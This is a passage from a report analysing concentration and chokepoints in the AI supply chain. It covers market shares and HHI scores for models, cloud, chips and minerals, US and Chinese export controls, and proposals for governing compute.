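Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. An index of 3,800 corresponds to about 2.6 such firms. The index squares each firm's market share, which puts most of the weight on the largest suppliers. A market of eleven firms, where one has 90% and the others have 1% each, scores 8,110, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly.

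Since 2023 the US competition agencies have treated a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold was previously 2,500. A market of five or six equal firms has an index of about 1,800. The agencies use the index mainly to judge mergers. If the firms with 30% and 20% shares in the first example merged, the index would rise from 3,800 to 5,000.

### From models to minerals

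Akimitsu put the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale, using the latest data available in July 2026.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
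| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply towards the raw inputs, while regulators and the public mostly watch the models.

The figures are deliberately low because Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that a source lists separately. The remaining suppliers, which the source groups together, count towards the size of the market but add nothing to the index, as if they were countless tiny firms. For cloud, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% in the third quarter of 2025. The cloud figure of 1,410 is the sum of the squares of those shares, with nothing added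 for the other 37% of the market.

Leaving out the smaller providers hardly matters here, because the next largest has about 4%. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts the three shares at 26%, 19% and 16% in the third quarter of 2026, which gives 1,293 by the same method. Adding the six providers with between 2% and 4% raises that only to 1,346. The cloud market grew by 55% over the year and became slightly less concentrated.

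Akimitsu also labels each figure by how good the evidence is. "Measured" figures come from official counts, such as the US Geological Survey's data on gallium. "Derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modelled" figures are documented estimates, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. A "proxy" stands in for something nobody has measured directly. The cloud figure is a proxy because it uses revenue in place of computing capacity. It is a rough one because AI-specific services make up only about a third of the cloud market, according to a Synergy estimate cited in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

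For AI chips, Akimitsu reports only Nvidia's share, 86%, which by itself would give an index of about 7,400. The 86% probably leaves out chips that companies design for themselves. Google's own chips provide about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so Nvidia can't provide 86% of the total.

A bigger problem with comparing the layers is that the packaging index counts suppliers by company, while the gallium index counts them by country. Several Chinese companies refine gallium, so an index by company would be lower. Counting by country makes sense if the government can give all of them the same order, as with the ten water utilities under a single government. But a fair comparison then has to count models by country too.

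The concentration index for graphite is 1,833 for reserves in the ground, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China holds 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Akimitsu infers that investment in refineries, more than geology, created most of these chokepoints. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, although each takes years.

### Many developers, two countries

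Using Epoch AI's list of frontier models, Akimitsu found that the concentration index by developer was only about 490 in 2025, the level that about 20 developers with equal shares would produce. The index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, above the 5,000 that two countries with equal shares would produce.

The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models on the list and American ones 68, which gives an index of just over 4,000. Model-making became more concentrated by country, but much of the apparent rise since 2023 depends on a few months of data. By this count, it is almost as concentrated as cobalt refining, though gallium is far more concentrated.

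The list also weights every model equally, so a little-used one counts as much as Claude. American companies make the three strongest model families in December 2026, and the best Chinese model is a few months behind.

### How concentrated the model market is

The figure of 1,150 for model use is the weakest in Akimitsu's table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many developers' models from one account. OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The figure is also based on tokens, so a cheap answer counts as much as an expensive one of the same length.

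Businesses that use platforms offering many AI models are unusual. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) analysed American businesses that pay for AI through the payments company Ramp. In June 2026, 5.8% of them used such a platform. The median business in that group spent $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the median business overall.

Market shares are very different when measured by spending instead of tokens. Vercel, another company that routes requests to models, publishes both. In July 2026 Anthropic had 30% of the tokens on Vercel's service but 65.1% of the spending, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). Anthropic's share of spending alone adds 4,238 to the concentration index.

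Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates business spending on AI, partly from a September survey of almost 400 American decision-makers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports the shares of spending on direct access to models, and the index is calculated from these shares.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| HHI of these three | 2,770 | 4,067 |

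Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures may be biased. Vercel's data also show Anthropic far ahead, but Vercel mainly serves programmers, among whom Claude is especially popular.

The two kinds of measure differ most for Chinese models, which accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July. Menlo estimates that open-weight models accounted for 19% of American businesses' tokens but only 4% of their spending on models, because open-weight models cost $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed models about $0.70. Chinese developers earned 89% of that 4%. OpenRouter has customers around the world and Menlo surveyed only Americans, which explains some of the gap, but price probably explains more.

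The leaders among consumers are different again. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in September, while Google's Gemini and Meta AI had about a billion each. Claude probably had far fewer. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI were the whole market, its concentration index would be about 3,360. The real figure is lower, because people also use other chatbots, including Chinese ones, and many use more than one.

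Measured by spending, the model market is well above the 1,800 threshold. Akimitsu's finding that it is the least concentrated layer holds only when concentration is measured by tokens on one platform or by number of models. Packaging, lithography and gallium still score about twice as high as the model market does by spending.

### Who owns the compute

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor, based on the maximum number of simple calculations each chip can do per second, and infers ownership from chip makers'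 sales, financial reports and analysts' estimates.

Google's one-quarter share contributes about 625 points to the index, and Meta owned 11% or 12% of the total. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the rest of the five companies' 71% equally, the five would score about 1,150 together, and more if the split were uneven. Compute is therefore not highly concentrated by company, but it is by country, since all five companies are American and their combined share alone adds more than 5,000 points.

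Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, rather than how much they owned. The estimates are in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | Likely range | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Mostly cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | Google, which owned about 5 |
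| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Mostly cloud providers |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Mostly Meta, which owned about 2.3 |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.55–0.7 | Mostly xAI itself |

OpenAI owned hardly any of its compute but may still have used more than Google's own lab. Google uses about half of its machine-learning capacity for cloud rentals and cloud products, and it needs more for services such as search. Companies with spare compute can also rent it to rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a whole xAI data centre and part of another.

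Together the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a newcomer with money could in principle find capacity elsewhere. That may not last if developers' compute grows faster than the world's total. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

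### Whether model-making tends towards monopoly

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that economies of scale in compute, data and talent push the market for models towards a few firms. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose training costs $5 billion and each unit of use costs $1 to serve. A developer that sells 10 billion units breaks even at $1.50 a unit, but one that sells 1 billion has to charge $6 to break even. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one, take its customers and lower its own average cost further.

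General models also have economies of scope, meaning that one product can serve many purposes. A general model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, so its developer spreads the cost of training over all of these uses, while the developer of a specialized model has to recover its costs from one.

Whether frontier AI becomes a monopoly depends on how fast the market grows compared with the cost of staying at the frontier. If customers together pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and keeping up costs each developer $10 billion a year, the market can support six developers. If that $60 billion surplus doubles and the cost of keeping up doesn't, the market can support twelve. If both double, it can still support only six.

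The market seems to have had room for more developers. Menlo estimates that businesses' annual spending on using AI rose more than fivefold, from $33 billion in 2025 to $177 billion in 2026, while OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined share of that business spending from 50% to 69%. Customers seem willing to pay a lot more for the best model than for one a few months older, which makes it hard for a follower to earn enough to catch up.

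New entrants are the main evidence against the theory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI already had Microsoft's money and GPT-3, and Anthropic now earns more from businesses than OpenAI does. DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, make some of the best open-weight models. In July 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google to rank second by tokens on Vercel's service.

Scale alone does not predict who leads. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions needed for a cutting-edge model, and judged that three of them, including Meta, had little to show for it. Google owns more compute than anyone, but its share of business spending on access to models fell by more than half in a year.

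These examples are stronger evidence against a single winner than against a small group of leaders. Anthropic had raised billions from Amazon and Google before it overtook OpenAI, and the Chinese entrants are widely used but have earned little revenue. 岳 reports a similar view from Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, who thinks the difficulty of building frontier models gives the top laboratories a huge advantage but that no company's lead is permanent.

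Customers' experience with one developer's model could make that developer's lead last longer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which a company builds an application on one developer's model and gets better at adapting that model with practice. Its experience is worth less with a competitor's model, so it may stay even if the competitor's is easier to adapt. When this effect is strong, the developer charges a low fee at first so that customers gain experience with its model. In this theory, rules that require openness can make AI more expensive for customers in the short run, because a developer that can no longer expect to keep them has no reason to charge them less at the start.

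The 6% of businesses in Ramp's data that used a platform offering many models do not look locked in. Of these, 85.8% also paid OpenAI and 93.2% also paid Anthropic. They already know how to work with several models, so they can move some of their work fairly easily, while the other 94% may find it harder.

### Why a high index is not the same as power

Economists have long warned against treating concentration as a measure of market power. In Akimitsu's summary of the debate, Carl Shapiro argues that a firm may have a large share because it is better or cheaper, so economists have to ask why concentration rose. Chad Syverson stresses that the answer also depends on how an economist defines and measures market power. Anthropic's growth is hard to interpret for these reasons. Its tokens cost about 4.4 times the average on Vercel's service, which could mean that it is exploiting customers who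 have no alternative or that they are paying for a better product.

How the market is defined matters as much as why a firm has its share. Anthropic has 55% of business spending on access to models, but its revenue in October was less than a quarter of the AI industry's total of $345 billion a year. Akimitsu cites research which found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. He argues that the layers he studies are narrow steps with hardly any substitutes, so a high concentration index there indicates a bottleneck. This is convincing for lithography and packaging, but less so for models, because customers can switch between them through OpenRouter.

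Concentration mostly bears on whether a buyer can find a timely substitute, which is one of the five conditions for leverage. Even on that question, a concentration index can mislead. The cloud market had a low index throughout the years when OpenAI's contract barred it from leaving Microsoft. The index also doesn't measure how much a supplier would lose by refusing a customer. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, but only a few chip makers buy them, so refusing one would cost ASML a large part of its sales.

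### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A supplier has more reason to use its position if it also competes with its customers, which is becoming more common. According to Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that AI giants listed in the United States have expanded from a couple of layers of the supply chain in 2000 to three or more on average. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix mostly operate in one.

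In Besanson's analysis, an AI company gives competing applications worse service than its own when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the profit from winning rivals' customers. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model (α), the supplier's profit per customer on its own application (m), that application's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the fees the supplier loses when rivals leave. It depends on the fee (p), a rival's likelihood of entering the market (ρ), how strongly that likelihood responds to the quality of service (η), and the quality rivals currently get (q).

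With invented values of α = 0.6, m = 10, S = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the left side is 1.68. If p = 2, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the right side is 1, and the supplier gains by making its rivals' service worse. If rivals can switch suppliers more easily and η doubles to 1, the right side is 2, and the supplier does better by treating them well.

Besanson roughly compared four companies, using public data rather than statistical estimates, and found that Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to favour their own products. The risk that Anthropic would do so was low in the consumer market but higher in programming, where its Claude Code competes with tools that depend on its models. Businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI programming tools, by Menlo's estimate, more than on any other AI application. Anthropic was willing to refuse one such tool, Windsurf, access to its models, although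 the reason seems to have been OpenAI's plan to buy the company.

A supplier can favour itself in less obvious ways. An assistant that routes requests among models or services can send more of them to its owner's than a neutral one would. A developer can also keep its strongest model for itself and a few partners. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners. Competition among ordinary models does little to reduce these partners' advantage. Restricting a dangerous model can also be a sensible safety measure, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the developer was motivated by safety or its own advantage. Besanson therefore wants developers to be open about who gets access to which models and how they will release them more widely.

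## Chips, chip-making machines and minerals

The most concentrated steps in the AI supply chain are in chip-making and metal refining. Several are chokepoints, where one company or country provides nearly all of the supply and a substitute takes years to build. The United States and China have used chokepoints against each other since 2022, so there is some evidence of how this kind of control affects frontier AI.

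### Why these products are hard to copy

ASML's best machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which each machine produces by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), these machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rival would also have to replace the specialised companies that make the lasers and mirrors.

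A factory without EUV can use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light, but it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, used this method to make 7-nanometre chips (the number names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip). According to the think tank CSIS, SMIC made the processor for a new Huawei phone in 2023, which allowed Huawei to return to 5G phones after years of American controls on chips, design software and equipment.

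Making good chips takes expertise as well as machines. A leading-edge chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps. If each step went right 99.9% of the time and a single failure ruined the chip, only about 37% of the chips would work. At 99.99%, about 90% would. TSMC's engineers have spent years finding and removing the causes of such failures, and much of what they know isn't written down. Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors, according to Akimitsu.

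Packaging and high-bandwidth memory are difficult for similar reasons, and a bad connection can waste a good processor. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing the type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

AI chips are the easiest of these products to replace, since Google, Amazon and Huawei all design their own. Much of the difficulty in replacing them comes from software. Epoch AI calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's CUDA. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, and to train on domestic ones at extra cost when they have to.

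### Why losing a metal is worse than paying more for it

Suppose a chip costs C to make, and its manufacturer uses x grams of a metal that costs p per gram. The metal's share of the cost is θ = px/C. If the price rises to k times its old level and the factory still uses x grams, the cost of the chip rises by (k − 1)px. As a fraction of the old cost, that is

(k − 1) × θ

If the metal is 0.01% of the cost of making a chip, a tenfold rise in the metal's price adds 9 × 0.01% = 0.09% to that cost. A chip that cost $3,000 to make would now cost $3,002.70. A thousandfold rise would add only about 10%. The increase would be smaller if the factory could use less of the metal.

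If a chip needs a metal and the factory can't get any, the factory can't make the chip. A manufacturer would pay almost any price to avoid that, so a supplier that only raises its price gets very little of what its position is worth. A large price rise also gives other companies a reason to start producing the metal, probably long before it hurts chip makers, whereas a sudden ban does its damage before new producers can start.

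Gallium fits this pattern well. The world produced about 909,000 kilograms of it in 2025, which would be worth about $0.9 billion at an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram. China would therefore give up very little revenue by refusing to sell.

Refineries that turn aluminium ore into alumina could recover gallium with extra equipment, so replacing Chinese gallium doesn't require a new mine. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore streams could supply five times current gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and a new producer would risk being undercut too. Minerals that do need a new mine often take a decade or more to go from discovery to first production.

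It is less clear how much a lack of gallium would harm AI. Gallium is used mainly in power electronics and radio components (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, 2025), while AI processors are mostly silicon. A shortage would first affect some of the parts around the processor, and less efficient silicon parts can replace some of them.

### Compute as a way to govern AI

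Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that governments could control compute more easily than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large AI projects are detectable, because they need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed. And a few companies dominate its supply chain. An algorithm is very hard to contain once someone publishes it. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

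They also listed weaknesses. Algorithms improve, so each year a developer needs less compute to build a model with a given ability. Small specialised models can be dangerous too. And controls give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need between about 28 and 11,000 in two years. Limits on compute may do little to slow this, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the improvement of algorithms.

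Developers can also split a training run among many small clusters connected over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated this under a proposed treaty that would exempt small clusters from monitoring. A group using 625 exempt clusters could match the compute used to train Meta's largest 2024 model, at about three times the cost of using one site. The hardware needed rises sharply beyond that scale.

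Developers can also add abilities after pretraining. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and that letting a model reason for longer takes no extra training.

These criticisms are strongest against a plan to stop anyone from ever gaining a given AI capability. They matter less for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because the side in the lead also benefits from better algorithms and can run them on more chips.

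### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States required licences to export advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, roughly the same arithmetic speed as the restricted models. A year later the government restricted the A800 and H800 too, and extended the rules to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

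In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences for advanced chip exports almost worldwide, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. Companies in countries such as Singapore could therefore keep buying the chips without a licence and renting them to Chinese customers, as Reuters explains in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

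The Trump administration also reversed its policy on direct sales, restricting the H20 in April 2025 and allowing it again in July. Beijing then reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy it. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, in return for 25% of the sales. The Commerce Department began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

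Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to support its own chip makers, so the United States can't gain leverage by offering it. A large number of H200s are nevertheless said to be in storage in Hong Kong.

The latest rule, on rented compute, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future restrictions. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, except for American buyers that meet reporting requirements, according to The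 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes as one of the main ways the rule could fail. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. Enforcement is also uncertain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a critic of the controls, resigned in November amid a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for diverting chips to China, but got his job back within days with Trump's help.

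### Why the United States needed its allies

The five largest makers of chip-making equipment supply about 70% of the market. Three are American, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. If only the American companies had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought some replacements from Japan and kept ordering ASML's older machines. Refusing to sell therefore has little effect unless all the alternative suppliers refuse too.

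The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by not granting an export licence. In 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Chinese factories had time to stock up before these rules took effect, and they kept the machines they already owned.

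The United States had some leverage over its allies. A California company makes the light source for ASML's EUV machines, and the United States claims legal authority over some foreign products made with American technology. It used that authority again in December 2024, when it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a market that South Korean companies dominate. ASML's best machines were still unavailable to China in August 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

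### What compute Chinese developers have

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tighter controls, put China's total AI compute at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in October 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute expected 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of that compute coming from chips designed in the United States.

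The institute estimates that chips rented abroad made up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at about a fifth, but it estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, because they tend to sit in larger clusters.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started with known cases, mostly from indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its rough guess was that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80%. A second estimate used the number of black-market sellers in China and the quantities they sell. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

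Trade statistics also suggest a lot of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Huawei's output is much smaller than its sales in China suggest. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300, so the company will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. The think tank CFR reached a similar estimate for 2026, 4% of Nvidia's compute, even though it assumed higher production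 than any public estimate.

Memory seems to limit Huawei more than processors do. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips. Huawei also got around the controls for a while by building up a stock of 2.9 million processors made by TSMC, which supplied much of its production in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder.

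The new rental rule could prevent a large part of the growth in China's compute. The Institute for Progress had expected rented compute to rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the rule stopped all of it, China would still have about 6 million in 2027, more than its total today. ChinaTalk estimates that for each tenth of China's rented compute the rule stops, the compute available for frontier training would be a little over a month behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half would put it five or six months behind.

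Some effects are already visible. Tencent's president told analysts that the company's model training would slow down. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Baidu, because the same rule requires chip manufacturers to check their customers more strictly.

### Bought time or faster substitution

Supporters of the controls point to the difference in compute. The United States has about 16 times as much as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. SMIC has found it hard to move beyond 7 nanometres without EUV machines, and CXMT wastes most of the advanced memory it makes. Supporters argue that the controls have delayed China's chip-making by years.

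Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned in 2025 that American curbs and Beijing's own policies would together build up China's chip industry, and said of his Chinese rivals, "They're nanoseconds behind us", according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Nvidia wanted to sell in China, but market figures partly support him. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

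The investment firm Bernstein puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 8% and Huawei's at about 50%, measured by sales and counting only Nvidia's legal ones. It expects Chinese chip production to exceed Chinese demand by 2028 (莊, 2026, *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%*).

The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Suppose a country used to buy 2 million foreign chips a year and now makes 1 million of its own instead, each a quarter as fast. Domestic makers' market share has risen from zero to 100%, but the compute the country adds each year has fallen by seven eighths. Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market is therefore compatible with Somala and Bye's four-year gap.

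It is also hard to tell how much of the substitution the controls caused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that they coincided with faster Chinese chip production. But China was already funding its chip industry well before 2022, and it turned away the H20 and H200 when it could have bought them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials held that selling China slightly older chips would weaken its drive for independence, but those refusals count against that theory.

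A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits what Huawei can sell them. The equipment controls have therefore probably done more than the chip controls to hold back Chinese chip-making, and the chip controls have probably done more to increase demand for Chinese chips.

After 2030 the critics may have a stronger case. Huawei plans to stack circuits to make up for its coarser printing, and aims to match the performance of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Caixin Global (2026). Nvidia is expected to start stacking its processors in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in its AI chips.

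The gap between the countries' models is still only months. Rented and smuggled chips, distillation and efficient training help explain why it is so much smaller than the gap in chips. But the gap in models may now grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates a gap of up to nine months if the limits on both rental and distillation hold. So far the controls have slowed Chinese developers by months but have not stopped any of the main ones from building advanced models.

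### China's controls on minerals

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls. After Trump announced worldwide tariffs in April 2025, China also required export licences for seven rare earth elements. It tightened the rare earth rules again that October, requiring case-by-case approval for material used to make advanced chips.

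China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States caused shortages there, and some companies brought in the metals through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Prices outside China rose sharply. There is no public evidence that the ban delayed a frontier model.

The minerals gave Beijing bargaining power over Washington. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the controls helped pressure the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea that October, and China suspended its minerals ban for a year. Washington suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The H200 agreement followed in December, though nobody outside the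 talks can tell how much the minerals contributed to it.

A year later the minerals seemed to have less effect. The United States announced its rental rule on 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China said the rule broke their understandings and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November it still extended its suspension of the ban, but only until 27 January 2027.

The suspension was extended only briefly, so the ban could soon return, and Beijing can still refuse individual shipments. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stresses that the general licensing requirements remain, as does the ban on exports to American military users. A licensing system can also give officials information about who will use the material and for what, which Farrell and Newman would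 call a panopticon effect.

China can afford to lose the sales, but using its minerals as leverage again would probably bring back American tariffs. It would also encourage investment that could end China's monopoly, though in late 2025 Western refining projects were still years from producing much. Beijing can easily check whether its demands are met, because tariffs and export rules are public. It has used its minerals to bargain over what governments do, and there is no sign that it has tried to change how American developers train their models.

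### Why ASML, TSMC and Nvidia have had little say

Each of these companies supplies something most frontier developers need. None is known to have used that position to change how a developer trains or tests its models, and the five conditions for leverage help explain why.

ASML and TSMC easily meet the first two, since developers need their products and can't replace them in time. Nvidia meets them less well, because Google trains Gemini on its own chips, Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI also buys from AMD.

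A company's power to refuse sales is less certain. In Europe, a dominant company that refuses a customer without good reason may break competition law. ASML refuses Chinese orders for its best machines because the Dutch government won't let it ship them.

Refusing to supply a customer would also hurt the supplier's own business. ASML has so few buyers that it needs TSMC nearly as much as TSMC needs ASML, and TSMC would face the same problem if it refused Nvidia. TSMC also depends on customers trusting it to make chips for all of them, including direct competitors. If it started to judge their products, they would have a reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up.

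The fifth condition, tying supply to conduct that the supplier can check, is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose ASML wanted every frontier developer to let outsiders test its models. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Nvidia sells many of those chips to Microsoft and other cloud providers, which rent them to developers. ASML would have to persuade each company to pass on the condition. By the time a developer broke it, the machine would have been making chips for years, including some for phones and cars.

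These companies also have little reason to ask, since they earn more when developers build more. Nvidia has, however, affected who gets compute. During the 2023 shortage, it reportedly gave generous supplies to CoreWeave, a young cloud company it had invested in. That helped developers who rented from CoreWeave, but it was a way for Nvidia to gain a customer that wasn't designing its own chips.

Governments lose little when they order suppliers to refuse sales, and they have mostly demanded that suppliers sell nothing to certain buyers. American export licences for the H200 chip, however, set conditions on conduct. Exporters must show that American customers won't run short of chips, and Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures and submit chips for independent testing in the United States. As ServerNews describes them, none of the conditions concerns how the buyer trains its models.

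Some researchers want governments to go further. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could restrict remotely, and training runs that need several parties' consent. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international system that would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training above a set compute limit. Equipment on the chips would check whether a data centre was training a model or only running one. That would meet the fifth condition if states trusted the monitors and couldn't tamper with them. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily while so few factories make them, but that finding those already sold would be much harder.

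## Government orders to AI companies

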